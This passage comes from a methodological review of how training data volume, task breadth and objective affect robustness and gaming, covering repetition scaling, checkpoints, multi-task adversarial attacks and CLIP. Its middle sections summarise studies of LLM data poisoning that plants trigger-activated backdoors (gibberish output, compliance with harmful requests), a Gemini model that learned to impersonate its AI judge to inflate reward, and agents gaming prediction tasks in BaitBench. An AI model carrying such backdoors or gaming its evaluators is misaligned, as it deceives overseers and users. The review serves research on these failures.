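To describe this pattern, Muennighoff and colleagues estimate how many new tokens the repeated ones are worth. If *R* = *E* − 1 is the number of repeats after the first pass, the effective amount of data is

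*D*′ = *U* + *U* × *R*\* × (1 − e^(−*R*/*R*\*))

where *R*\* is a constant fitted to the results. A larger *R*\* means that repeats keep their value for longer. The table uses *R*\* = 15 as an illustration.

| Passes | Tokens processed, as a multiple of *U* | Worth in new tokens, as a multiple of *U* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 7.8 |
| 40 | 40 | 14.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.0 |

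Training a language model for a single pass on four times as much text will lower its loss, but mostly because the model trains for longer. Four passes over the original text would produce almost the same loss. When the number of training steps is fixed, loss should therefore hardly change over a fourfold range of data. If robustness changes over that range, general language ability is an unlikely explanation.

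When the amount of data varies over a wider range, the models trained on little data will also be worse at their ordinary task, so the outcome measure must account for differences in ability. Too much repetition can raise the loss on unseen text through overfitting. For several models trained on 100 million tokens, this loss had risen by the 200th pass through the data and later fell again.

The number of useful passes also depends on model size. Muennighoff and colleagues compared two models trained with the same compute on the same 25 billion distinct tokens. One had 8.67 billion parameters and was trained for 7.1 passes, and the other had 6.34 billion and was trained for 9.7. The smaller model reached a slightly lower loss, 2.359 against 2.376. Fixing the distinct data and the compute therefore still leaves a trade-off between model size and repetition.

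*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) applies a similar approach to language models that generate text by gradually filling in masked tokens. It models loss as a function of model size, the amount of distinct data and the number of passes over that data, and examines how many passes a model can make before its performance declines. The limit of four passes came from models that predict the next token, so it may not hold for other types of model. A small change in loss also does not guarantee a small change in robustness or gaming, which these experiments did not measure.

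### An image study that varied data and steps separately

Varying both the amount of data and the length of training gives more information than varying the data at a fixed number of steps. An early example is *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, in which Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers of two sizes, ResNet-50 and the larger ResNet-101x3, which is deeper and three times as wide. They used training sets of about 1 million to 13 million images from the ImageNet-21k collection and schedules from 112,000 to 1.12 million steps, and trained every pairing of the two. They then fine-tuned each model on ImageNet and measured its errors on several sets of changed images, such as blurred photographs and objects in unusual positions.

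Going from the smallest training set and shortest schedule to the largest and longest reduced the larger model's errors by 20% to 30% on most of these tests. More images helped at any fixed number of steps, but the longest schedule gave worse accuracy than one of 457,000 steps unless the model had the full 13 million images. The researchers think overfitting is the likely reason. With the longest schedule and 1 million images, a model sees each image 130 times as often as with the shortest schedule and 13 million images.

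Using only the longest schedule would have overstated the benefit of extra images for a well-chosen training run, because models trained on the small sets would have seen the same images too many times. This problem would not have been visible with only the shortest schedule. The result also depended on the source of the images. With JFT, another large collection, the longest schedule often helped even with only 1 million or 5 million images.

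The larger model's advantage generally grew with more images and longer training. Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern in their brain-activity models, which had 2 million to 92 million parameters. Across 12 prediction tasks, such as estimating a person's age, larger models gained more from extra recordings, and this difference was greater at the end of training than halfway through.

Djolonga and colleagues found that scale improved plain accuracy on the changed images much more than accuracy on ImageNet itself. Later work by Miller and colleagues suggests comparing such gains with the log-odds line. If the line's slope is 1, a rise in accuracy from 80% to 82% on standard images predicts a rise from 50% to about 53% on changed ones. Some of the extra gain may therefore be what the line predicts rather than a special gain in robustness.

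Shi and colleagues' work also suggests that ImageNet accuracy alone may be a poor baseline for these models, because they had learned from images outside ImageNet before fine-tuning. The experiment is still good evidence that more images improve accuracy on changed inputs at a fixed model size and number of steps, but it is weaker evidence that they improve robustness beyond the effect of better general accuracy.

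### Why a checkpoint is a poor substitute

Training a separate model for each amount of data takes a lot of compute. Checkpoints from a single long run require no extra training, but they are an imperfect substitute. If a model makes one pass through its data, a checkpoint saved a quarter of the way through has used a quarter of the examples, but, as with the Pythia checkpoints, its learning rate has not fallen as far as it would have in a run planned to end there.

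The size of the difference depends on the schedule. Muennighoff and colleagues used a common one in which the learning rate follows a cosine curve down to a tenth of its peak. Leaving out any initial warm-up, the learning rate after a fraction *f* of the run is

rate = peak × (0.1 + 0.45 × (1 + cos π*f*))

| Share of the long run completed | Learning rate at the checkpoint | Learning rate at the end of a run planned for that length |
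|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% of peak | 10% of peak |
| 25% | 87% | 10% |
| 50% | 55% | 10% |
| 75% | 23% | 10% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

Each training step relies on a small batch of examples, so its direction is partly noise. A high learning rate moves the weights quickly, which is useful early on, but it also keeps them jumping around a good solution. As the rate falls, the weights settle and the loss usually drops. Comparing the checkpoint at 25% with the finished model would therefore overstate the benefit of the extra data, because part of the improvement comes from the lower learning rate. The effect of the lower rate on an attack's success rate is harder to predict, because settling can change a model's weaknesses as well as its accuracy.

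For this reason, Muennighoff and colleagues gave every run its own complete schedule. An option that takes less compute is to continue training briefly from each checkpoint while lowering the learning rate, and to count the examples used in that stretch as part of the data. Checkpoints are safer for comparing model sizes at the same step, as with Pythia, because every model has completed the same share of its schedule. Ye and colleagues similarly compared their models at equal fractions of their planned training, although the models had not used equal compute at those points.

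In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that had already learned from more clean text would need more poisoned examples. Poisoned examples are harmful documents planted in a model's training data, in this case to create a backdoor. The researchers took checkpoints of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model at steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000, then trained each on ten batches of poisoned text.

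Souly and colleagues used step 142,000's low learning rate for all three checkpoints, because at the original rates each poisoned batch would have changed the earlier checkpoints more. The backdoor worked well at every checkpoint after four poisoned batches. When they restored the original rates, the backdoor needed roughly the same number of batches, but the results at step 35,000 were noisier.

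Fixing the learning rate removed one confounder from the poisoning stage, but the earlier checkpoints still had not gone through the low-rate part of training. Later checkpoints had also seen more clean text and taken more training steps, so the experiment tests the combined effect of the two.

### When size and data rise together

In the main experiment of the same study, a few extra runs can separate the effect of model size from that of data. Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that an earlier study had found to make the best use of compute. They increased the data with model size because developers usually train larger models on more text. An earlier poisoning study had used the same number of tokens at every size.

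Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. An attack counted as successful if adding the trigger to a prompt increased perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, by more than 50. With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size, even though these documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest.

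The ladder alone does not show that size and data are irrelevant. Suppose the outcome depends on model size *N* and tokens *D* as follows:

outcome = *a* + *b* × log *N* + *c* × log *D*

If *D* = 20*N*, this becomes

outcome = constant + (*b* + *c*) × log *N*

The ladder can estimate only the sum of *b* and *c*. A flat result could occur because both are zero or because they cancel out. For example, larger models might learn the backdoor from fewer examples, while the additional clean text dilutes its effect. Adding more sizes to the same ladder would not distinguish these explanations.

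Souly and colleagues dealt with this by training the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. The table gives the approximate training data in billions of tokens.

| Model size | Half | Usual amount | Double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 2 billion | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| 7 billion | – | 140 | – |
| 13 billion | – | 260 | – |

These eight combinations required 72 models, because each was tested with three numbers of poisoned documents and three seeds per number. In each of the first two rows, the amount of text varies fourfold at a fixed model size. The attack had a similar effect across each row, which suggests that *c* is close to zero. Since *b* + *c* is also close to zero, *b* must be too. Comparing the 600-million-parameter model trained on 24 billion tokens with the 2-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion checks *b* more directly, because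 the models differ more than threefold in size but have nearly the same amount of data.

This conclusion assumes that the effect of data is also small for the two larger models, each of which was trained on only one amount of text. In the extra runs, doubling the amount of distinct text also doubled the number of training steps, so the runs could not show what would have happened if the model had trained for just as long by repeating the original text.

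The spacing of the poison levels also limits what the final results can show. None of the attacks with 100 documents succeeded, while those with 250 did, so one model could need 110 documents and another 240 without changing these results. Results from during training give some evidence against such a difference. The poisoned documents were spread evenly, so every model had seen the same number of them at a given fraction of its run, and the backdoors started working at similar points, with the closest agreement at 500 documents.

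Souly and colleagues tested a wider range of data at one model size by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion parameters, to comply with harmful requests only when the requests included a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on attack success, which again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The main runs used a constant learning rate, so a falling rate could not explain the result. But each of these runs made a single pass over its data, so the number of training steps again increased with the amount of data.

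### Gaming with fewer training questions

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested how the amount of data affects reward hacking. They used reinforcement learning to train a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model's verdicts as the proxy reward. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could also measure the trained model's true accuracy and how often the judge's verdict was wrong.

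In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the answer was right. During training, the reward kept rising while accuracy on new problems peaked and then fell. The model learned tricks such as adding fake comments from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, it was impersonating the judge or a critic in about 90% of its solutions. The researchers also tested a version they call debate, in which a critic argued against each solution, and this delayed the decline in accuracy.

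Kenton and colleagues then repeated the training on a random 20% of the problems, keeping all other settings the same. The same pattern developed faster, which they describe as faster reward hacking. Reward rose more quickly on the training problems. On new problems, it rose more slowly after an initial period, and accuracy was worse than with the full dataset.

They also trained a version whose reward came from checking the final answer. When there were fewer training problems, the gap between scores on training problems and new ones widened much more for this version than for the one with an AI judge. They suggest that the same tricks can fool the judge on many questions, while mathematical skills are more specific to each question. If so, a model could learn to game the judge from a small dataset and still do it on unfamiliar problems.

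For a given number of steps, a model trained on a fifth of the problems sees each one five times as often. The faster gaming could come from this repetition or from the lack of variety. Results for repeated text are only a rough guide here, because the model writes new solutions each time it sees a problem. Training on the smaller set for a fifth of the steps would help separate the two explanations, since each problem would get as much training as in the original run.

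The experiment also used only one smaller dataset, so it shows the direction of the effect but not how gaming changes across a range of dataset sizes. The judge was fixed, so the experiment varied only the problems used to train the model. When researchers train a reward model on human preferences, the amount of preference data is a separate factor.

### Data in the task is not training data

*BaitBench* reports a similar-looking result for a different kind of data. Prasad and colleagues gave AI agents tables with 100, 10,000 or 100,000 rows and asked them to build a model that predicted one column. Across the three types of task, the share of runs judged to be gaming fell as the tables grew.

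| Rows in the table | Gaming rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70.7% | 66.3% to 75.1% |
| 10,000 | 52.7% | 50.6% to 54.9% |
| 100,000 | 47.9% | 45.1% to 50.5% |

The agents' own weights and training data stayed the same. The number of rows is a property of the task, like its difficulty or time limit, so the result provides no evidence about whether training an agent on more data would make it game less. Grouping this result with the mathematics experiment as two cases of "less data, more gaming" would conflate two factors.

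Prasad and colleagues suggest that larger tables make the legitimate pattern easier to find. The decline did not appear in one of the three tasks, where many rows came from the same source, such as one user or device. An agent could look up that source's earlier values instead of predicting new ones. Prasad and colleagues think the agents kept using this shortcut because it remained the easiest way to get a high score, even with more rows.

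Some of the overall decline may also come from how the researchers measured gaming. A fifth of each table served as the public test, so the test had only 20 rows in the smallest tables and 20,000 in the largest. On the task whose labels are coin flips, random guesses score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 11 points on 20 rows but only 0.35 points on 20,000. An agent that tries many solutions on 20 rows and keeps the best can easily get a high public score by luck, and that score will not carry over to the hidden test. The judges' instructions allowed them to count a gap between the public and hidden scores as gaming even if the code contained no deliberate shortcut.

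To find out how the amount of training data affects gaming in this setting, researchers would have to train versions of one agent on different amounts of data while keeping their tables the same size.

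## Varying the number of tasks

Changing the number of tasks usually changes the amount of data as well, because

total examples = tasks × examples per task

Suppose a classifier learns one task from 80,000 examples, in 800 updates of 100 examples each. A researcher who wants to compare it with an eight-task classifier could train the second classifier in at least three ways.

| Run | Examples per task | Total examples | Updates | Updates' worth of training per task |
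|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task | 80,000 | 80,000 | 800 | 800 |
| Eight tasks, same total | 10,000 | 80,000 | 800 | 100 |
| Eight tasks, same data per task | 80,000 | 640,000 | 6,400 | 800 |
| Eight tasks, same total, same updates per task | 10,000 | 80,000 | 6,400 | 800 |

Keeping the total number of training examples fixed tests a claim about how to divide them among tasks, such as "80,000 examples of one task give a more robust classifier than 80,000 examples spread evenly over eight". If the eight-task classifier does worse on the original task, this may be because it trained on only an eighth as many examples of that task.

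Keeping the data per task fixed tests what happens when a developer adds seven tasks, each with its own data, to an existing system. Any gain in robustness may then come from having eight times as much data rather than from the added tasks. An extra run with one task, 640,000 examples and 6,400 updates would help separate these effects, because it uses the same total data and number of updates as the eight-task run and differs only in breadth.

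Matching the updates per task while keeping the total data fixed shows whether too little training on the original task explains a loss in performance. This requires eight times the compute and eight passes through every example, which again makes it hard to separate the effect of training steps from that of distinct examples.

The trade-off is milder when one input carries labels for several tasks. A photograph of a street can have one set of labels for the objects in it and another for their distance from the camera, so a single update can train the model on both tasks. Adding the second task leaves the number of images and updates unchanged but doubles the labels per image. A gain could come from the extra information about each image rather than from the variety of tasks.

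Adding tasks usually also changes model size. Multi-task networks typically have a shared encoder and a separate output head for each task. With an encoder of 20 million parameters and heads of 1 million each, going from one task to eight raises the total from 21 million to 28 million, while the number of encoder parameters per task falls from 20 million to 2.5 million. The result also depends on which tasks the researcher adds, since eight nearly identical tasks add little breadth.

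### The case that more tasks make a model harder to attack

The best-known claim that task breadth helps comes from Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*. They studied attacks that change an image's pixels too slightly for a person to notice. For a small change of size *r*, an attacker can raise the loss by at most about *r* times the size of the loss's gradient, which measures how steeply the loss rises as the pixels change.

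If the loss is the average over *M* tasks, its gradient is the average of the tasks' gradients. When these point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and the size of the average falls in proportion to 1/√*M*. Related tasks cancel less. If every pair of gradients has the same correlation ρ, the general formula that Mao and colleagues derive becomes

vulnerability ∝ √((1 + (*M* − 1)ρ) / *M*)

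With eight tasks, this is 0.35 times the single-task value at ρ = 0, 0.75 times that value at ρ = 0.5, and equal to it at ρ = 1.

The argument concerns an attacker who wants to raise the average loss over all the tasks. It does not imply that learning extra tasks protects any one of them, which would require training to change that task's own gradient. The paper illustrates the difference with a trained segmentation model, which labels every pixel of a street scene by object type. The researchers treated each output pixel as a task and found that the gradient shrank as they included more pixels in the attacked loss, although the model stayed the same.

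They therefore also attacked single tasks. On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, they compared models trained on a main task alone with models trained on the same images plus an auxiliary task. Their main attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, here by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels. A model trained only on segmentation scored 48.6 out of 100 on clean images and 10.2 after 100 steps of PGD. Adding the task of reconstructing the input image raised the score under attack to 11.2. The attack still removed most of the model's accuracy, so "more robust" here means a small improvement.

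The larger experiment used Taskonomy, a collection of indoor scenes, and 11 tasks. Mao and colleagues trained a model on each task alone and on each of the 110 pairings of a main task with an auxiliary one. Under attack, 90 of the 110 paired models did better on the main task than the single-task model, with an average improvement of 10%. The effect depended heavily on the auxiliary task. For one kind of depth estimation, adding a surface-curvature task cut the error under attack by 39%, while adding a shading task raised it by 17%.

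They tried weights of 0.1 and 0.01 for the auxiliary task in the loss and kept whichever gave the higher robust accuracy, which favours the paired models. If the auxiliary task had no effect, the better of two paired runs would still beat a single baseline run by chance two-thirds of the time, or in about 73 of 110 pairs. The observed 90 is higher, but each group of ten pairs shares one baseline, so the 110 comparisons are far from independent.

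Mao and colleagues also reported that an auxiliary task helps models trained on attacked images, raising their segmentation score under attack by 2.4 points. But their published algorithm updates the multi-task model twice for every batch of images, once on an attack against the main task and once on an attack against all tasks. The single-task model gets only one update per batch, so part of the gain may come from the additional training.

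### Which controls changed the conclusion

In *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning* (2022), Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same 11 Taskonomy tasks, using 935 models. They found that adding tasks did not reliably increase robustness, and they varied several features of the experiment to find out why.

The multi-task models had no reliable advantage over single-task models when the attack could change pixels by more than 4 levels, the limit in Mao and colleagues' test of task pairs. Encoder size also mattered. Mao and colleagues had used ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on Taskonomy. With the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, 80% of the multi-task models were more vulnerable than their single-task counterparts when the attack targeted one task. The effect of task breadth therefore seems to depend on model size, which an experiment with one encoder could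 not show.

Ghamizi and colleagues also point to the type of limit placed on an attack's changes to an image. The advantage held when they limited the overall size of the change (the L2 norm), but not when they limited the change to each pixel (the L∞ norm). This alone cannot explain the disagreement, because Mao and colleagues' experiments used the L∞ limit too.

The two teams also measured robustness differently. Mao and colleagues compared errors after the attack, while Ghamizi and colleagues compared the relative increase in error that the attack caused. The choice of measure can reverse a result, as it does for one pair of tasks in Mao and colleagues' data, where the main task is detecting edges in three dimensions and the auxiliary task is estimating curvature.

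| Model | Clean error | Error after attack | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges only | 4.6 | 15.9 | 2.4 times the clean error |
| Edges and curvature | 3.7 | 14.8 | 3.0 times the clean error |

The paired model makes smaller errors both before and after the attack, but it looks more vulnerable by the relative measure because its clean error fell proportionally more than its error under attack. This effect, rather than the experimental controls, may explain some or all of the difference between the two papers.

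Task weighting was the most revealing control. Ghamizi and colleagues first weighted all tasks equally, then used weights that earlier researchers had tuned to stop any one task from dominating training. They tested both weightings with ordinary PGD and with Auto-PGD, which adapts its step size as it runs. These are the relative increases in error for depth estimation when it was trained alone or with one of four other tasks.

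| Attack | Depth alone | With a partner, equal weights | With a partner, tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 5.6 | 5.3 to 6.9 | 1.3 to 2.0 |
| Auto-PGD | 23.9 | 13.5 to 25.0 | 13.1 to 23.9 |

Tuning the weights seems to make the model about three times as robust against PGD, but the tuned models do about as badly against Auto-PGD as those with equal weights. The tuning made the gradient less useful to a simple attack without removing the weakness. Mao and colleagues chose their weights by testing against attacks, so some of their gains may come from the same effect, although they did use stronger attacks on Cityscapes.

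The choice of partner task still mattered under Auto-PGD. Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that every main task they tested has at least one partner that makes it less vulnerable. Their Auto-PGD figures support this for four of the five tasks. The exception is edge detection, where the relative increase was 82 for the single-task model and between 135 and 172 with any partner at equal weights. *GAT* (Ghamizi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) later added auxiliary tasks to adversarial training for cases where training data is limited.

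### The same tasks with more or less sharing

Because new tasks compete for a shared encoder, it helps to vary the sharing while keeping the tasks fixed. *Attacking All Tasks at Once Using Adversarial Examples in Multi-Task Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) did this with networks ranging from a separate encoder for each task to one encoder for all of them. It measured the average degradation in performance from an attack on all the tasks, as a percentage of clean performance. This figure can exceed 100% because errors can more than double.

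| Tasks and sharing | Parameters | Average degradation |
|---|---|---|
| Three tasks, separate encoders | 63.8 million | 88% |
| Three tasks, slight sharing | 62.3 million | 121% |
| Three tasks, one encoder | 21.3 million | 109% |
| Five tasks, separate encoders | 106.4 million | 270% |
| Five tasks, one encoder | 21.3 million | 193% |

They conclude that sharing makes models more vulnerable. On the three-task data, total parameters drop threefold between the extremes of sharing, so comparing only those extremes would confound sharing with model size. The slightly shared model is more informative because it has nearly as many parameters as the separate encoders but is still much more vulnerable. The five-task data, from Taskonomy, show the opposite trend between the extremes, so the conclusion does not hold for every set of tasks.

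They also found a likely mechanism in the three-task data. With separate encoders, an attack on segmentation alone affected the other two tasks only 2% as much as it affected segmentation. With a shared encoder, this rose to 46%. Sharing lets a change aimed at one task disturb the others, which works against the cancellation in Mao and colleagues' argument.

### One to sixteen tasks in small mathematical worlds

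Photographs make it hard to control how tasks relate. *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (Meng, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) uses generated problems instead. This study and the others in the rest of this section measure generalisation, meaning how well a model performs on new tasks or inputs, and not resistance to attack or gaming.

One of the two worlds consists of tasks about whole numbers, such as adding, finding a remainder and reversing digits. Meng and colleagues trained models on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 of these tasks and kept four related tasks for testing. For each number of tasks, they trained a four-block transformer and a simpler network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), with three seeds each, for 30 models in total. The other world has 32 properties of permutations (orderings of a list), which they split into two pools of 16. They trained transformers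 on tasks from one pool and tested them on the other, using a different split for each of three seeds.

Every main run had 20,000 updates of 64 examples each, or 1.28 million examples. If the tasks have equal shares, a model with one task processes 1.28 million examples of it, and a model with sixteen processes 80,000 of each. The researchers fixed the training budget despite this difference because they considered differences in total training the more serious confounder.

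The clearest result is for predecessor, the task of subtracting one from a number. After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 20 examples of this task. They also trained nine control models, some without the tasks most closely related to predecessor and some with more updates. The transformers' accuracy was as follows.

| Pretraining | Examples processed per task | Accuracy on predecessor |
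|---|---|---|
| 4 tasks | 320,000 | 0.3% |
| 8 tasks | 160,000 | 72% |
| 8 tasks without "successor" | 183,000 | 17% |
| 16 tasks | 80,000 | 21% |
| 16 tasks, twice the updates | 160,000 | 36% |

The jump in transfer between four and eight tasks is weak evidence about the effect of task count, because the eight-task set includes successor, the task of adding one, and the four-task set does not. Successor would probably have produced the jump earlier if it had been among the first four tasks. Removing it lost most of the benefit, even though each remaining task then got slightly more training. The effect of relatedness therefore holds under this control, despite a wide spread between seeds.

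Less training per task explains only part of the drop in accuracy from eight tasks to sixteen. Doubling the updates gave each of the sixteen tasks as much training as in the eight-task run, but accuracy rose only from 21% to 36%, still half the eight-task figure. Limited capacity may be another reason. At the original number of updates, the transformer's accuracy on ordinary addition fell from 86% with eight tasks to 35% with sixteen, so it was learning some of its training tasks less well. Training a larger model on the same sixteen tasks would test whether capacity contributes to the drop.

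The other held-out number tasks showed little transfer. With eight tasks and 20 examples, accuracy was 8% on modular addition, below 1% on least common multiples and zero on sorting.

Breadth also changed the models' internal states. Meng and colleagues froze each model and fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts the answer to an unseen task from the model's internal numbers. For whole numbers, the share of variation the probes explained rose from 0.20 with one task to 0.37 with sixteen in the transformer, but showed no such rise in the MLP. For permutations, it rose from 0.21 with one task to 0.31 with eight and was 0.30 with sixteen, while an untrained network scored 0.22. The controls for exposure and related tasks do not cover these probe results. The different splits of the permutation tasks make it less likely that one lucky choice of tasks explains the rise for permutations.

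For permutations, the measured benefit of pretraining depended on the learning rate during fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 20 examples of each new task, models pretrained on one task reached 17% accuracy and those pretrained on sixteen reached 34%. A network with no pretraining also reached 34%, so pretraining seemed to give no advantage, but that network used a higher learning rate. When the researchers used the same rate for both, sixteen-task pretraining improved accuracy by 12 percentage points at the low rate and 3 at the high rate.

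The test closest to a robustness test used numbers of seven to ten digits, while the models had trained on numbers of up to five. Neither architecture improved steadily on the longer numbers with more tasks. Accuracy on long additions was zero in every mixture that included addition.

Meng and colleagues also varied the relatedness of tasks while keeping their number at four. They trained pairs of models on separate sets of permutation properties, with zero, one, two or four mathematically related pairs of properties between the sets, and compared the models' internal states. The similarity of these states did not rise consistently with the number of related pairs. The design is still useful for robustness studies because it separates two aspects of breadth, the number of tasks and their relatedness, that usually change together.

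### Thresholds in the number of tasks

Sixteen tasks may be too few to show some effects of breadth. In *Only-IF*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) trained small language models to apply replacement rules to strings of letters. For example, the rule "aa becomes bac" turns "caaba" into "cbacba". The training set always had one million examples, so adding rules meant fewer examples of each.

With the total number of training examples fixed, models trained on fewer than 300 rules failed on new rules, even with more than 3,000 examples per rule, while models trained on more than 1,000 rules succeeded with fewer than 1,000 examples per rule. Extra data therefore cannot explain the improvement.

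The number of rules can overstate how varied the training tasks are. When the researchers made some of 1,000 rules much more common than others, accuracy on new rules dropped sharply, because the model hardly ever saw the rare ones. An uneven mixture of 10,000 rules did not cause this drop. Similar rules also added less variety. Models trained on up to 500 rules with heavily repeated letters, such as "aaabbbccc", never learned to handle rules with less repetition.

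*Only-IF* reports an effect in the same direction with a larger model and a harder task. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a broadly pretrained language model, on 50,000 examples of algebra rules such as *a*² − *b*² = (*a* + *b*)(*a* − *b*). Accuracy on unfamiliar rules rose as they increased the number of rules and reduced the number of examples of each.

For a specialist model, however, more variety helped only up to a point. In another fixed-budget experiment, the researchers replaced some examples of the specialist rules with examples of other rules. As the share of other rules grew, the model's accuracy on more complicated uses of the specialist rules rose and then fell.

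Work on in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in its input without changing its weights, suggests why thresholds occur. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on three kinds of problem: predicting draws from an urn of coloured balls, linear regression and classification. They compared each model's predictions with those of two ideal strategies. A memorising strategy assumes that the current task was in the training set, while a generalising strategy allows for any task of the same type.

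A simplified urn problem shows how the strategies differ. Suppose a model has trained on only two urns, one with 90% red balls and the other with 10%, and now sees seven red balls in ten draws. The memorising strategy assigns nearly all the probability to the 90% urn and predicts red with 90% probability. The generalising strategy gives every proportion of red equal prior probability and predicts red with probability (7 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 67%. If the balls come from a new urn, the generalising strategy will usually do better.

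In all three settings, models trained on few tasks behaved like the memorising strategy and models trained on many tasks behaved like the generalising one. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Memorising predicts best on the training tasks, but it becomes more complex as the number of tasks grows, and training tends to favour simpler solutions.

The threshold also depends on the length of training. With an intermediate number of tasks, models first generalised and then switched to memorising as training continued. The time before this switch grew more than proportionally with the number of tasks. Researchers who test models at only one point in training could therefore place the threshold too low or miss the switch, so they should test each task count at several points.

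## Varying the objective

When researchers report that they changed a system's objective, they may have made any of three different changes.

| Change | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Loss function | The images and the information supplied about them | Predicting an image's class directly, or matching the image to the phrase "a photo of a duck" |
| Labels or reward signal | The training algorithm | Rewarding a chatbot for refusing a request, or for sharing words with a reference answer |
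| Optimisation algorithm | The reward and the data | Two ways of adjusting a model after scoring several of its answers |

Any of these could affect robustness or gaming, so an experiment should change them one at a time or cross them in a grid. This is difficult because changing the objective often means changing the data too. An ordinary image classifier needs a label from a fixed list for every training image, and people usually have to assign those labels. CLIP learns from images and their captions instead. Its contrastive loss trains the network to represent an image and its own caption by similar lists of numbers, and mismatched images and captions by different ones. The web contains so many captioned images that OpenAI could train CLIP on 400 million of them, while the standard ImageNet training set has 1.2 million images. Comparing CLIP with an ImageNet classifier therefore mixes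 the effects of the loss, the labels, the amount of data and its source.

### What made CLIP robust

Most ImageNet classifiers lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on a newly collected version of the ImageNet test, but CLIP loses only 6. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) considered five possible causes: the number of training images, their source, the captions, the contrastive loss, and the text prompts that CLIP uses to classify images after training.

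They ruled out the number of images as an explanation without new training runs. Taori, Miller and their colleagues had already found that training on random subsets of the data changes a model's accuracy but not its effective robustness, which is how far its accuracy on changed images exceeds what its standard accuracy predicts.

To test the effect of the captions, Fang and colleagues matched 463,622 ImageNet images to the titles, descriptions and tags that Flickr users had given them, so that they could train the same image network on the same images in several ways.

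| Loss | Text or label for each image | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Original Flickr text | 31.5% |
| Contrastive | "A photo of a" and the class name | 50.5% |
| Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers | Class label | 48.7% |

Replacing the Flickr text with class names raised accuracy by 19 points. Changing the loss while supplying the same class information changed accuracy by only 2 points. Neither change improved effective robustness. Starting with the text network from OpenAI's trained CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captions, also raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

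The next comparison used YFCC, a set of 14.8 million captioned Flickr images. Training on YFCC does make CLIP more robust. Fang and colleagues took a network trained on the images alone with SimCLR, a contrastive method that matches altered copies of the same image. They fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose text named exactly one ImageNet class. The fine-tuned network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the changed images, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% of a CLIP model trained on all the captions. Its effective robustness was also similar.

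SimCLR is contrastive, so the contrastive loss was still a possible cause, but models trained on ImageNet with several contrastive methods had little or no effective robustness. Changing CLIP's prompts did not explain its robustness either. Some prompts increased effective robustness, but only as much as replacing some of the model's answers with random guesses would have. Random guesses are equally accurate on both tests, so they reduce the drop in accuracy without improving the model.

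That left the source of the images as the main cause. Arranging the results as a grid shows one gap in this argument.

| Training method | ImageNet images | YFCC images |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, with captions | Little effective robustness | High |
| Contrastive on images, then class labels | Little | High |
| Class labels from the start | Baseline | Accuracy too low for a useful comparison |

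The last cell is unclear because the caption search produced class labels for only 11% of the YFCC images. The grid shows that a contrastive loss is not enough for robustness, but it does not rule out that varied images help only models trained with such a loss.

Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, kept CLIP's loss fixed and compared six sources of captioned images. Training on Shutterstock images gave the best results on sketches, while Reddit images gave the highest effective robustness to unusual backgrounds and viewpoints. When they mixed equal amounts of YFCC and LAION, a collection from across the web, at a fixed total of 15 million images, effective robustness fell between that of the two sources alone. The same was true when they used all 30 million images. Adding another source can therefore dilute the benefit of the best one, so data diversity alone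 does not fully explain the gains in robustness.

*A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) supports the distinction between data source and data size. Models trained on LAION subsets of 80 million to 2 billion images followed the same robustness trend, while models trained on another dataset followed a different one.

### Why another study found more causes

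Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, agreed that captions are unnecessary but found that the network's architecture, its size, the image resolution and the set of classes can all matter. They assembled JANuS, a collection of images from 100 classes with both labels and captions, and trained more than 25 models on it. CLIP's loss gave no robustness advantage at any amount of data. A ResNet-50 trained with ordinary cross-entropy on 2.4 million images was about as accurate and robust as OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50. The image networks in the comparison were matched, but the caption-trained models were larger overall because they also need a text network.

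The effect of the objective depended on the classes. A caption-trained ResNet-50 scored 74% on 100 varied classes but only 9% on 100 dog breeds. Among more than 650 public models, those trained on captions were more robust on the varied classes but not reliably so on the breeds or on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, at least among models trained on fewer than 400 million images.

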